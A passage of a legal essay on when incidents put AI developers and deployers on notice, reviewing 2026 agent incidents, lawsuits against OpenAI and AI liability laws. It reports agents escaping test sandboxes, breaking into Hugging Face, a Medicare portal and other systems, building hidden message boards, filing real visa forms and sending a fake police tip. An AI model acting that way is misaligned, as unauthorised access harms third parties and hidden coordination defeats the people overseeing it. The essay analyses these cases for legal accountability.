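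All this assumes that the deployer knows about the update. If a developer changes a hosted model without telling its customers, they have no reason to think their tests are out of date, and responsibility for the change should stay with the developer. But deployers can't claim ignorance of changes they make themselves, even when the model stays the same. If a marketplace raises its agent's refund limit from $50 to $5,000, its earlier tests didn't cover what the agent would do when a buyer could gain that much by lying.

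## When should an earlier incident count as notice?

A deployer can dismiss a test as artificial, but not a real failure. Incidents are still imperfect warnings, because they usually happen at a different organisation, whose agent had different tools and permissions, and the news may take months to come out. In 2026 several of the largest AI developers disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. Some lawyers now argue that nobody can claim to be surprised when an agent does this again.

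### Who knew what in 2026

OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. During testing, its agents had escaped from a sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says it learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it days later.

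Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google then confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

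OpenAI's later disclosures concerned government systems. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), an internal agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, and emailed the agency responsible on 10 September. The public learned of the breach about two weeks later, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it in a speech at the United Nations (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The agent had reached four Australian government systems in all.

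*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode to the government.

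| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July | Days later, by its own account | 21 July |
| OpenAI agent at the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | About 24 September |
| Anthropic model on the State Department site | May and August | Before its October disclosure | October |

The incidents became public in a different order than they happened. The Medicare breach and a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a public software repository, both happened before the attack on Hugging Face. On 1 July, an outsider could not have known about any of them.

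### Can only the first organisation plead surprise?

American hacking law requires proof that access was knowing or intentional, which is difficult to show when no human at the companies involved had told an agent to break in anywhere. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, responded to this difficulty in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026). He said that the first organisation could say it didn't know an agent would act like that, but "once we've had a second or third or fourth, we can't say that anymore".

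The argument is strong for other developers running similar tests. After 21 July, any laboratory that gave agents hacking exercises had a specific reason to check whether its sandbox was cut off from the internet. Anthropic's visa applications show how much the date matters. As of May, no developer had announced an incident of this kind, but by August OpenAI had, and Anthropic had begun to disclose its own. Anthropic could fairly have been surprised in May that a model under test had acted on a live outside system, but that surprise would be much harder to justify in August.

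Kajunju goes too far, however, in treating a repeat incident as "at a minimum knowing". A developer that has read about the Hugging Face incident knows that its own agents might break out, which gives it reason to check. If it carries on without checking, it may be reckless or negligent, but it lacks the near-certainty that the *Model Penal Code* requires for knowledge.

The law professor Paul Ohm argued at a Senate hearing that the reports on Hugging Face would read like an indictment that includes a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The comparison shows well how serious the conduct was, but it assumes that a company can be held to know what its agent knows. The law attributes an employee's knowledge to the company, but it has no settled rule that does the same for software.

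Kajunju's rule is also too lenient on the first organisation to have a particular kind of failure. An organisation can receive private warnings before there are any public ones, and two lawsuits allege that OpenAI did.

### What OpenAI allegedly knew before the attack

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. The suit alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the intrusion "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Much of its evidence comes from OpenAI's technical report and a separate report by METR, both published on 26 August.

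Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out the dates in the complaint. LASST alleges that the agents had found a way onto the internet by 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack. On 26 June they took administrator control of an internal software tool, which they had also turned into a hidden message board. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents quickly built another message board and began to break into Hugging Face on 10 July, in an attack that involved about 700 of them.

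The two days between shutdown and restart seem to be LASST's best evidence. The restart resembles General Strugar's decision to order a new attack without checking that his safeguards were working. But the strength of this evidence depends largely on why OpenAI's staff took the tool offline. If they had seen that agents were controlling it, they had reason to know that the agents might do so again, and restarting with a clean copy of the tool was not enough. If they had seen only that something had compromised it, OpenAI's position is closer to that of Orić, who knew of crimes but, as far as the trial judges found, did not know that his own subordinate had taken part in them.

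LASST also relies on what the agents wrote as they worked. According to METR's report, some agents described their conduct in their reasoning as "out of scope and unethical". That text was on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's later review covered billions of runs, too many for people to read in full, but OpenAI could have used software to search for such phrases. It had good reason to do so in tests that it ran without the filters meant to stop dangerous hacking. This supports a finding that OpenAI should have known, but it's weaker evidence of wilful blindness, because the agents' reasoning doesn't show what anyone at OpenAI believed.

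LASST may never get to argue this at trial, because it must first show that it was itself injured. It claims as its injury the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public about the incident. A court could reject that claim and dismiss the case without deciding what OpenAI knew. LASST seeks an injunction against further unauthorised access, not damages. It also cites California's bar on arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but that rule only removes a defence and doesn't prove knowledge.

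California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

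"Ignored" and "missed" describe different faults. If OpenAI's staff ignored the signs, they had the information and OpenAI had reason to know. If they missed the signs, OpenAI's monitoring was at fault, and Bonta would need a standard closer to "should have known". The complaint keeps both possibilities open, which is sensible before the state has seen OpenAI's internal records. It also uses OpenAI's ignorance against it. OpenAI had assured the public that it watched these tests constantly, yet it learned of the attack from the victim, which suggests that either the monitoring was poor or the assurance was misleading.

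Bonta also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Without dates, that number is weak evidence of notice, like the 229 crashes in *Benavides v. Tesla*. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only in a review after July, and it may have found many of the others the same way. Incidents that OpenAI discovered in August can't have given it notice in July, though they could count as notice before any later failure.

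OpenAI called LASST's suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the Hugging Face incident was serious. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that OpenAI responded to California by saying the state "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. OpenAI added that it had published two detailed reports, told the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. If the problem is common to the industry, OpenAI may not have been unusually careless. But the same response will make it very difficult for OpenAI, or any other major developer, to claim surprise next time. Both cases were still at an early stage in early December 2026, with no reported rulings.

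### What other deployers ought to know

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, extend the argument from developers to everyone who deploys an agent. They argue that because agents in published incidents have exceeded their instructions and taken unauthorised, irreversible actions, a deployer "knows or ought to know" that such harm can happen. In their view, an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk, so a deployer cannot use it as an excuse.

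In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a well-established negligence case, workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in an Edinburgh street. A boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the defendants liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

The difficulty is how broadly to describe the harm. A burn is a fairly narrow category, but "unauthorised, irreversible actions" would include a deleted database, a break-in at a government portal and perhaps a refund to a dishonest buyer who has since disappeared. If one published incident put every deployer on notice of everything in that category, the result would again be close to strict liability.

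In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and it struck a woman in the road. Balls had left the ground about six times in thirty years, so the club had notice that this could happen. The club still won, because the chance of hitting anyone was so small that a reasonable club could disregard it. Earlier incidents can therefore make a harm foreseeable without obliging anyone to take every possible precaution against it.

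Blycha and colleagues accept that courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the seriousness of the harm, so their practical conclusion is more modest than their claim about knowledge. They write that a responsible director could not authorise an agent without measures that limit its authority and allow someone to revoke it. General news about agents is enough to justify these measures, because limiting permissions and keeping an off switch cost little and protect against many kinds of failure without anyone having to predict them. The news alone would not oblige a small shop to buy the elaborate system of legal registration and automated checks that the paper proposes. For more expensive or more specific precautions, a claimant should have to point to a more specific warning.

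### From a hacking test to a complaints department

Suppose the online marketplace runs its refund agent on a public model from OpenAI. Whether the attack on Hugging Face counts as notice about that agent depends on how similar the two cases are in model, permissions and possible harm.

The models were related but not the same. OpenAI's agents ran on an internal research model without the filters it uses to block dangerous hacking in its public products. That difference weakens the warning but doesn't eliminate it. Filters stop certain kinds of output, but they may not remove the tendency to treat a barrier as an obstacle to finishing the task. Four developers have reported agents that entered outside systems, so the marketplace also can't assume that the tendency is limited to one company's model.

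Permissions matter more. The agents in the test could run code, and the exercise required them to attack things. An agent that can only read a complaint and call a refund tool has no obvious way to break into another company, so the Hugging Face incident gives almost no notice to a marketplace using such an agent. It would give more notice if the marketplace had let the agent use a web browser and run programs, perhaps to check parcels on couriers' websites.

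The possible harm is different too. The marketplace's sellers fear wrongful refunds, and a break-in during a hacking test is almost no evidence of whether an agent will check for a return receipt. A seller who cited the Hugging Face incident in a claim for $30 should lose on that point. A courier whose systems the agent had broken into would have a much better argument.

The less dramatic incidents are more useful warnings for ordinary businesses. According to Information Age, the agent in the Medicare case was researching medical spending and had not been asked to hack anything. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it turned to the Medicare portal and got in. A marketplace whose agent browses couriers' websites should recognise the pattern, because its agent will sometimes meet a page it has no permission to open. The Medicare agent lacked the usual safeguards,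 so the case does not show that a public model would do the same, but it does give the marketplace a reason to test what its own agent does at a login page.

The visa applications are an even closer precedent. Filling in forms is office work, and a filter against hacking probably wouldn't have flagged the applications, since the website accepted them. The model went wrong by switching to a live system when the practice system failed, much as the PocketOS agent's work in a staging environment ended with the deletion of live data. Both cases count as notice to any deployer that tests an agent on dummy orders while the agent can still reach real ones.

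### Where the warning comes from

A deployer's own near misses should count most. Suppose an employee at the marketplace notices that the agent is about to refund $4,000 for goods nobody returned, and cancels the payment. Nobody has lost anything, but the same model, instructions and permissions could cause a loss next time. If supervising refunds is part of the employee's job, the marketplace has notice as soon as the employee sees the mistake. An incident can stop counting as notice once the deployer fixes its cause, as the ICTY judges accepted when Hadžihasanović had dealt properly with an earlier crime, but cancelling one payment doesn't fix the cause. OpenAI's restart on 7 July illustrates the danger of leaving the cause unfixed, because, according to LASST, the agents rebuilt what the shutdown had removed.

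If the vendor has sent a message naming the version and the fault, the deployer can argue about little except how it responded. A vague message that "agents may occasionally behave unexpectedly" should carry hardly more weight than common knowledge. Otherwise, vendors could shift their responsibility to customers by sending one every week.

Regulators' alerts are usually less specific to one product but harder to dismiss as gossip or marketing. An alert to a particular industry should put careful businesses in it on notice, even if they use another vendor's agent, if the alert describes a fault their own agents could share. A general announcement that a government is worried about AI should not count, because it describes no fault.

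A news report can call for inquiry before it is proven, even though an early article may be wrong about the cause and a business can't redesign its systems after every headline. Unproven allegations from outsiders put Hadžihasanović on notice, though rumours alone did not. A deployer can treat a single unconfirmed post as rumour, but it should check its own agent once a developer or a victim has confirmed the event.

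Incident databases make these reports easier to find. The AI Incident Database collects published accounts of harms and near misses involving AI systems, and the OECD runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the news. A deployer can search both for its vendor or the agent's intended task in a few minutes, so it is reasonable to expect a search before launch. A deployer should not be treated as knowing every entry, just as it should not have to know every page of a system card. An entry should count as notice if a sensible search for the agent's model or task would have found it. An empty result proves little, because these databases miss incidents that nobody published.

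### How soon public knowledge becomes notice

A warning delivered directly should count as notice almost at once, though the Medicare emails show that a warning can arrive well before anyone reads it or confirms the problem. OpenAI's message reached the agency, Services Australia, at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, in an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and found the message on Friday afternoon. They confirmed the weakness the following Tuesday. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

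Under a rule like the one in Kansas, the agency had notice when the email arrived, since it had offered that address for such messages. The duty to investigate can fairly start then. The duty to repair the portal became much stronger on the Tuesday, when staff knew that the report was right. The same should apply to a deployer that receives a warning from its vendor. It need not disconnect its agent the moment an email arrives, unless the possible harm is severe, but it can't delay notice by checking its inbox only once a month.

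OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay in sending the email. Of the 84 days between the breach and the email, 29 came after OpenAI had recorded the incident. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating first and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. An early warning, even a short one, is more useful to someone who can still prevent harm than a complete account that arrives later.

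Notice is harder to date when an incident is published to the world, because nobody delivers the report to a particular deployer. A sensible rule would start notice when a careful deployer of that kind of agent would next have checked for such news. For a refund agent with a $50 limit, a monthly check seems enough. A security firm that lets agents probe clients' networks should check daily, and should have examined its own isolation within days of 21 July. Starting notice on the day of the first article would put a shop owner at fault for being on holiday that day, while starting it only when someone at the company had read the article would give companies a reason not to read.

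A fixed grace period of, say, thirty days would be easier for courts to apply, and it would work reasonably well as a presumption for low-stakes agents. It would be dangerous as an entitlement, because a deployer could keep running an agent for a month after learning that it might destroy a client's data. Anyone who had read the incident report would have notice from the day they read it, whatever the period. A deployer that launches an agent, changes its model or widens its permissions should also get no grace period for incidents already published, because it can check for them before it acts.

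Notice can also grow as details emerge. On 21 July outsiders learned that OpenAI's agents had escaped a sandbox and used stolen credentials. Other organisations could not compare their own set-ups with OpenAI's in any detail until the two technical reports came out on 26 August. The July announcement was enough to oblige developers to check their sandboxes, but a court should not deem them to have known what the reports explained before the reports were published.

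### Incidents that stay private

All this assumes that incidents become public, and many do not. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies currently decide how, when and what to report. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) reports that investigators are examining tens of thousands of cases. OpenAI told California of more than 80 losses of control. These numbers probably count very different things, from trivial rule-breaking to serious intrusions, and without agreed definitions nobody can tell how much the public record leaves out.

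Even governments have struggled to get information from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that 15 states have jointly demanded information from the company. California Attorney General Rob Bonta issued a subpoena in September and alleges that OpenAI responded mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted documents. OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively. A marketplace without subpoena power is unlikely to learn more than Bonta did.

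Under-reporting distorts a notice rule based on public incidents in two ways. It excuses deployers who would have acted if they had known, which is fair to them but leaves their customers without a claim based on notice. It also makes the most open developer look the most dangerous. If Anthropic publishes an incident and a rival conceals an identical one, the rule puts only the deployers using Anthropic's model on notice, although both groups of deployers face the same risk.

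Part of the remedy is to date each organisation's knowledge separately. A developer should count as knowing about an incident from the day its staff recorded it, whether or not it told anyone. For the Medicare breach, that means 12 August at the latest. If another agent with the same weakness had broken into a second portal on 1 September, OpenAI could not have argued that the first breach wasn't yet public, but a retailer using its models could have. A deployer also shouldn't be able to treat a vendor's silence as reassurance. When one developer reports a fault that could plausibly affect similar models, customers of its competitors have a reason to ask their own vendors about it and keep a record of the answer.

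On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's new AI task force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, warning that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) links the demand to Anthropic's disclosures about government systems. According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing. Days later the Force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

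A 29-day gap like OpenAI's would clearly fail a demand for immediate disclosure, although the demand is not a statute. But the process Michael is designing, as Hoefer describes it, sends reports to federal officials, not to the businesses that use the models. A report that stays in a government file puts the government on notice and perhaps helps a court establish when the developer knew about the incident. It doesn't warn the marketplace unless officials or the developer pass the information on.

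## What must a deployer know under the laws and bills written for AI?

Negligence and the older rules about notice already apply to AI agents, but legislatures have started to write rules specifically for AI. Some of these rules depend on what a company knew about its system, while others apply regardless of what it knew. Not all of them cover deployers.

| Law or proposal | Whom it reaches | What they must have known | Status in early December 2026 |
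|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | "Reason to consider" that use may present a risk | Starts on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers, and deployers that cannot reach the provider | Awareness of a serious incident | Depends on the same high-risk rules |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, importers and anyone who substantially modifies a product | Nothing, but an undiscoverable defect can be a defence | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
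| California Civil Code, section 1714.46 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Sets no standard | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Anyone who breaks into a computer | Intent or knowledge | In force |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of agents that hack | Reportedly recklessness for operators, "knew or should have known" for developers | Announced on 1 October 2026 |
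| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers that modify or misuse a system | Depends on the type of claim | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | Developers and deployers | That the harm was foreseeable | Discussion draft of March 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Nothing, and reasonable care is no defence | Discussion draft of October 2026 |

The last four are proposals in the US Congress. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

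### Europe's duty to monitor and suspend

Article 26 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a rule of command responsibility for deployers. A deployer of a high-risk system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and assign a competent person with real authority to oversee it. If the deployer has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and "suspend the use of that system".

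"Reason to consider" is close to the ICTY's "reason to know", since both depend on information that someone already holds. But the AI Act adds a duty to monitor, so a deployer that never monitored its system can't use the defense that it saw nothing. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them, which preserves evidence of what it could have seen. The required response is also stronger, since a deployer has to stop using the system, whereas the ICTY judges expected General Strugar to make inquiries when he learned of a risk.

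The weak point is that the provider writes the instructions. If the instructions don't mention that a system tends to accept false claims of authorisation, a deployer could arguably follow them fully and never watch for the problem.

Article 26 is also limited to high-risk systems, which are mainly those used for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and border control, or as safety components of regulated products. The online marketplace's refund agent falls into neither category, but an agent that screened the marketplace's job applicants would be covered. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the start of the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys.

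Article 73 covers serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report an incident to the authorities once it has established that its system probably caused the incident, and at most 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies such an incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duty.

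A provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later, so it couldn't use an unfinished investigation to justify a delay like OpenAI's 29 days in the Medicare breach. But the time limits start when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so a provider that rarely looks for incidents has fewer deadlines to meet. The deployer's duties to monitor and pass on what it finds partly make up for this.

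Neither article entitles anyone to compensation. A regulator can fine a deployer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 26, but a person harmed by the system has to sue under some other law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with such claims, but withdrew it in 2025. It would have let courts presume a link between a deployer's failure to monitor or suspend a high-risk system and what the system did.

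### Defective software in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and gives victims a claim. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The victim has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless or knew of the defect.

A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Because the test is what anyone could have discovered, this defence would do little to help a developer that ignored another laboratory's published findings. The relevant period also continues after the sale for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, so a developer that can update a hosted model can't rely only on what was known at launch. Judge Bloom made a similar point about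 warnings that arrived after McGee had bought his Tesla.

The Directive applies to an ordinary deployer only if the deployer substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. A shop that runs a downloaded model unchanged does not count as a manufacturer, but a bank that retrains one for a new purpose may.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they did not use professionally. The marketplace's sellers would get nothing because their loss is financial. The car rental companies whose bookings disappeared in the PocketOS deletion would also get nothing, because those were business data. Agents can easily cause the kind of financial loss that this excludes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes a report that Operator,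 an experimental OpenAI agent, spent someone's money without permission, and argues that the same failure of safeguards might have allowed much larger losses.

### The autonomy defence in California

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", but can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

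In a Californian court, then, the marketplace couldn't argue that the agent itself decided to pay the refunds, but it could still argue that nobody had any reason to expect them. The parties could therefore still dispute what the marketplace knew or should have known. The section also creates no new claim, so the sellers would still have to prove negligence, breach of contract or some other wrong. Judges may find it hard to tell these two arguments apart, because "the agent did something nobody could have predicted" is a permitted argument about foreseeability but sounds very like the forbidden one.

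The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has similarly refused to treat agents as independent actors. The FTC can act against an unfair business practice without proving that the company intended harm. To get civil penalties for a breach of one of its rules, however, it must show that the company had actual knowledge or "knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". The second standard is a statutory form of constructive knowledge, but it concerns whether the company knew that the rule prohibited the practice, not whether it knew that its agent was likely to fail.

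### Hacking law and the missing intent

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is much less useful against a company whose agent breaks into somebody's computer. One of its main offences applies to a person who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Another requires only recklessness about the resulting damage, but the access must still be intentional. Some victims can sue under the Act, but they have to prove one of its offences.

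The Justice Department's manual for prosecutors also requires them to show that the defendant knew why the access was unauthorised. Johnson mistakenly attributes this requirement to the law itself. The manual guides the department's own cases, and a court in a private suit need not follow it. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present statute for the recent agent hacks.

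Suppose the marketplace lets an agent check parcels on couriers' websites, and the agent gets past a login page and copies other customers' delivery records. The marketplace's managers had read about the Medicare breach but never tested what their agent did at a login page. They had notice, and a court might well call them reckless, but none of them intended the agent to access those records. An employee who did the same by hand would probably have committed a crime.

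According to Stanciuc, the law professor Gabriel Weil fears that an agent could do something for which a person would be prosecuted, and that current law would hold nobody responsible. His concern is persuasive for hacking law but too broad if it includes civil claims. The courier could sue the marketplace for negligence without proving that anyone wanted the break-in, though some American courts restrict such claims when the loss is purely financial.

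At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm said intent is a standard written for human perpetrators, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent commits a cyberattack. Consumers would still have to prove the intent the CFAA now requires, so this change would achieve little unless Congress also relaxed that requirement.

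### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy propose to change the mental state required for liability. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the CFAA to cover operators and developers of agents that hack. Hawley's press release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the bill as "announced". Graham (2026) writes in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators have introduced it, but LaCasse mentions only plans to do so.

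Accounts of the required mental states also differ. The most detailed is a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). According to the report, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or should have known that their agent was capable of hacking and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Its description of operators is confused, because it refers to an operator who clearly knows that the agent will "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking.

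An agent can't be reckless in the legal sense, so the bill probably requires the operator to be reckless. That reading fits the plan Hawley had announced two days earlier, which would make users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call. In the courier case, managers who ignored a known and serious risk of break-ins could be liable under a recklessness standard, but probably not if the bill required them to know that the agent would hack someone.

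Hawley's earlier plan also referred to "reckless design" by AI firms, which is much harder to prove than "should have known". Either the senators tightened the rule for developers or one of the accounts simplified it. If 葉 is right, the two standards resemble those in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, with developers treated like military commanders and operators treated more leniently, like civilian superiors. A company such as OpenAI that runs its own agents would be both a developer and an operator.

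On 葉's account, the developer has to know only that the agent *can* hack, not that it is likely to attack anyone. The leading developers test their models' hacking skills and publish the results, so they would meet that condition from the first day. A trial would then be about whether the safeguards were reasonable. This is ordinary negligence, which seems fair for a civil claim but is much harder to justify as a crime, especially as Murphy has raised the prospect of prison for executives. Damaška's objection to convicting careless commanders of intentional crimes would apply to careless executives too. The *Model Penal Code* would at least require a gross departure from reasonable care.

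The bill would do nothing for the marketplace's sellers, because paying a wrongful refund isn't hacking.

### Bills that mostly spare deployers

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin, would apply product liability law to AI systems. It covers "financial or reputational injury" as well as physical harm, so the sellers could bring claims under it, but mostly against the developer.

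What the developer must have known depends on the claim. A claimant who alleges inadequate warnings must prove that the developer knew of the risk or "reasonably should have foreseen" it, given the scientific knowledge of the time. One who alleges a careless design must normally show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. But when the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, the developer is liable even if it "exercised all possible care". The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer couldn't avoid these rules merely by showing that it hadn't expected a behaviour.

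A deployer is liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system, or intentionally misuses it and so causes the harm. Using the system as the developer intended counts as neither. Suppose the marketplace runs its refund agent on a system sold for customer service, receives ten complaints from sellers and ignores them all. It has not modified or misused the system, so it would not be liable under section 102 however much it knew.

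Conversely, if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to answer for the developer's faults. A marketplace that chose a model from a foreign company with no American presence could therefore have to pay for a defect it had no way to discover. It could then try to recover the money from the developer, but that is unlikely to be easy if the court couldn't reach the developer. The bill would require foreign developers to appoint someone in the United States to accept legal papers, which might make such cases rarer.

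So the AI LEAD Act makes a deployer's knowledge nearly irrelevant without imposing strict liability on deployers in general. It applies a "should have known" test to victims, who have four years to sue from when they discovered, or with reasonable care should have discovered, the harm and its cause. The sellers could probably still bring ordinary negligence claims against the marketplace, because the bill displaces state law only where the two conflict.

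Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act is simpler. Trahan released it as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it aims to make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

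Among the proposals, Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act comes closest to ordinary negligence for deployers. It would give both developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The draft bears the president's name but does not reflect his current preference for using existing law.

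### Lawsuits without new rules

The White House has changed its emphasis on AI liability during 2026. The Fulcrum describes a federal framework from early in the year that warned Congress against open-ended liability and opposed holding developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Trump also said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

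Bessent describes something close to strict liability, which existing law seldom provides for software. Under current law, most claimants would have to prove that a company was careless, and the company could answer that it had no warning. In a criminal prosecution for hacking, intent would be hard to prove. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, who thinks it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. To get the result Bessent describes, the administration would probably need a new law or years of favourable court decisions.

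Ohm has more confidence in the courts. He told senators that the common law, the rules judges develop case by case, is "flexible and adaptable enough" to apply old principles of liability to new situations. He pointed to state tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence, and to the FTC's powers over unfair and deceptive practices. But he also wanted Congress to impose strict liability. Roll Call reports this as a proposal for developers, while LaCasse includes deployers and limits it to serious physical injury or death connected with an AI-related cyber incident. The two positions are compatible because judges can adapt the idea of reasonable care to an AI agent but are much less likely to abolish the need to prove carelessness without legislation.

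### The case for strict liability

The main argument for strict liability is about incentives. Axios describes liability as a direct financial reason to identify risks, test for them and build protections before release. Negligence also provides this incentive, but only for precautions that a claimant can prove it was unreasonable to omit.

Suppose the marketplace's agent makes $150 of wrongful refunds a month, and a better check on returns would prevent nearly all of them for $100 a month. Under negligence, the marketplace pays only if the sellers can show that a careful business would have installed the check. Under strict liability, it owes the $150 regardless, so it saves money by installing the check before anyone has warned it. If the check cost $200, the marketplace would leave it out, but the sellers would still get their money back. If wrongful refunds cost more than the agent saved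 in wages, the marketplace would have a reason to stop using it. Courts in negligence cases seldom consider whether the agent was worth using at all, because they look mainly at how carefully the business ran it.

Strict liability also suits risks that remain after everyone has been careful, which is why the law has long applied it to activities such as blasting. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that frontier AI is one of very few industries that could cause a catastrophe, yet it faces almost none of the accountability that the law imposes on far less dangerous activities. The Institute has drafted a model state bill that would make frontier developers, but not deployers, strictly liable for catastrophic harm.

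The argument is strong for catastrophes, because victims would struggle to prove what a developer's staff knew, and the developer has much more control over a model's dangerous abilities than any customer does. It doesn't follow that the developer should also pay for every $30 refund, which may depend more on how the marketplace set up its payment tool.

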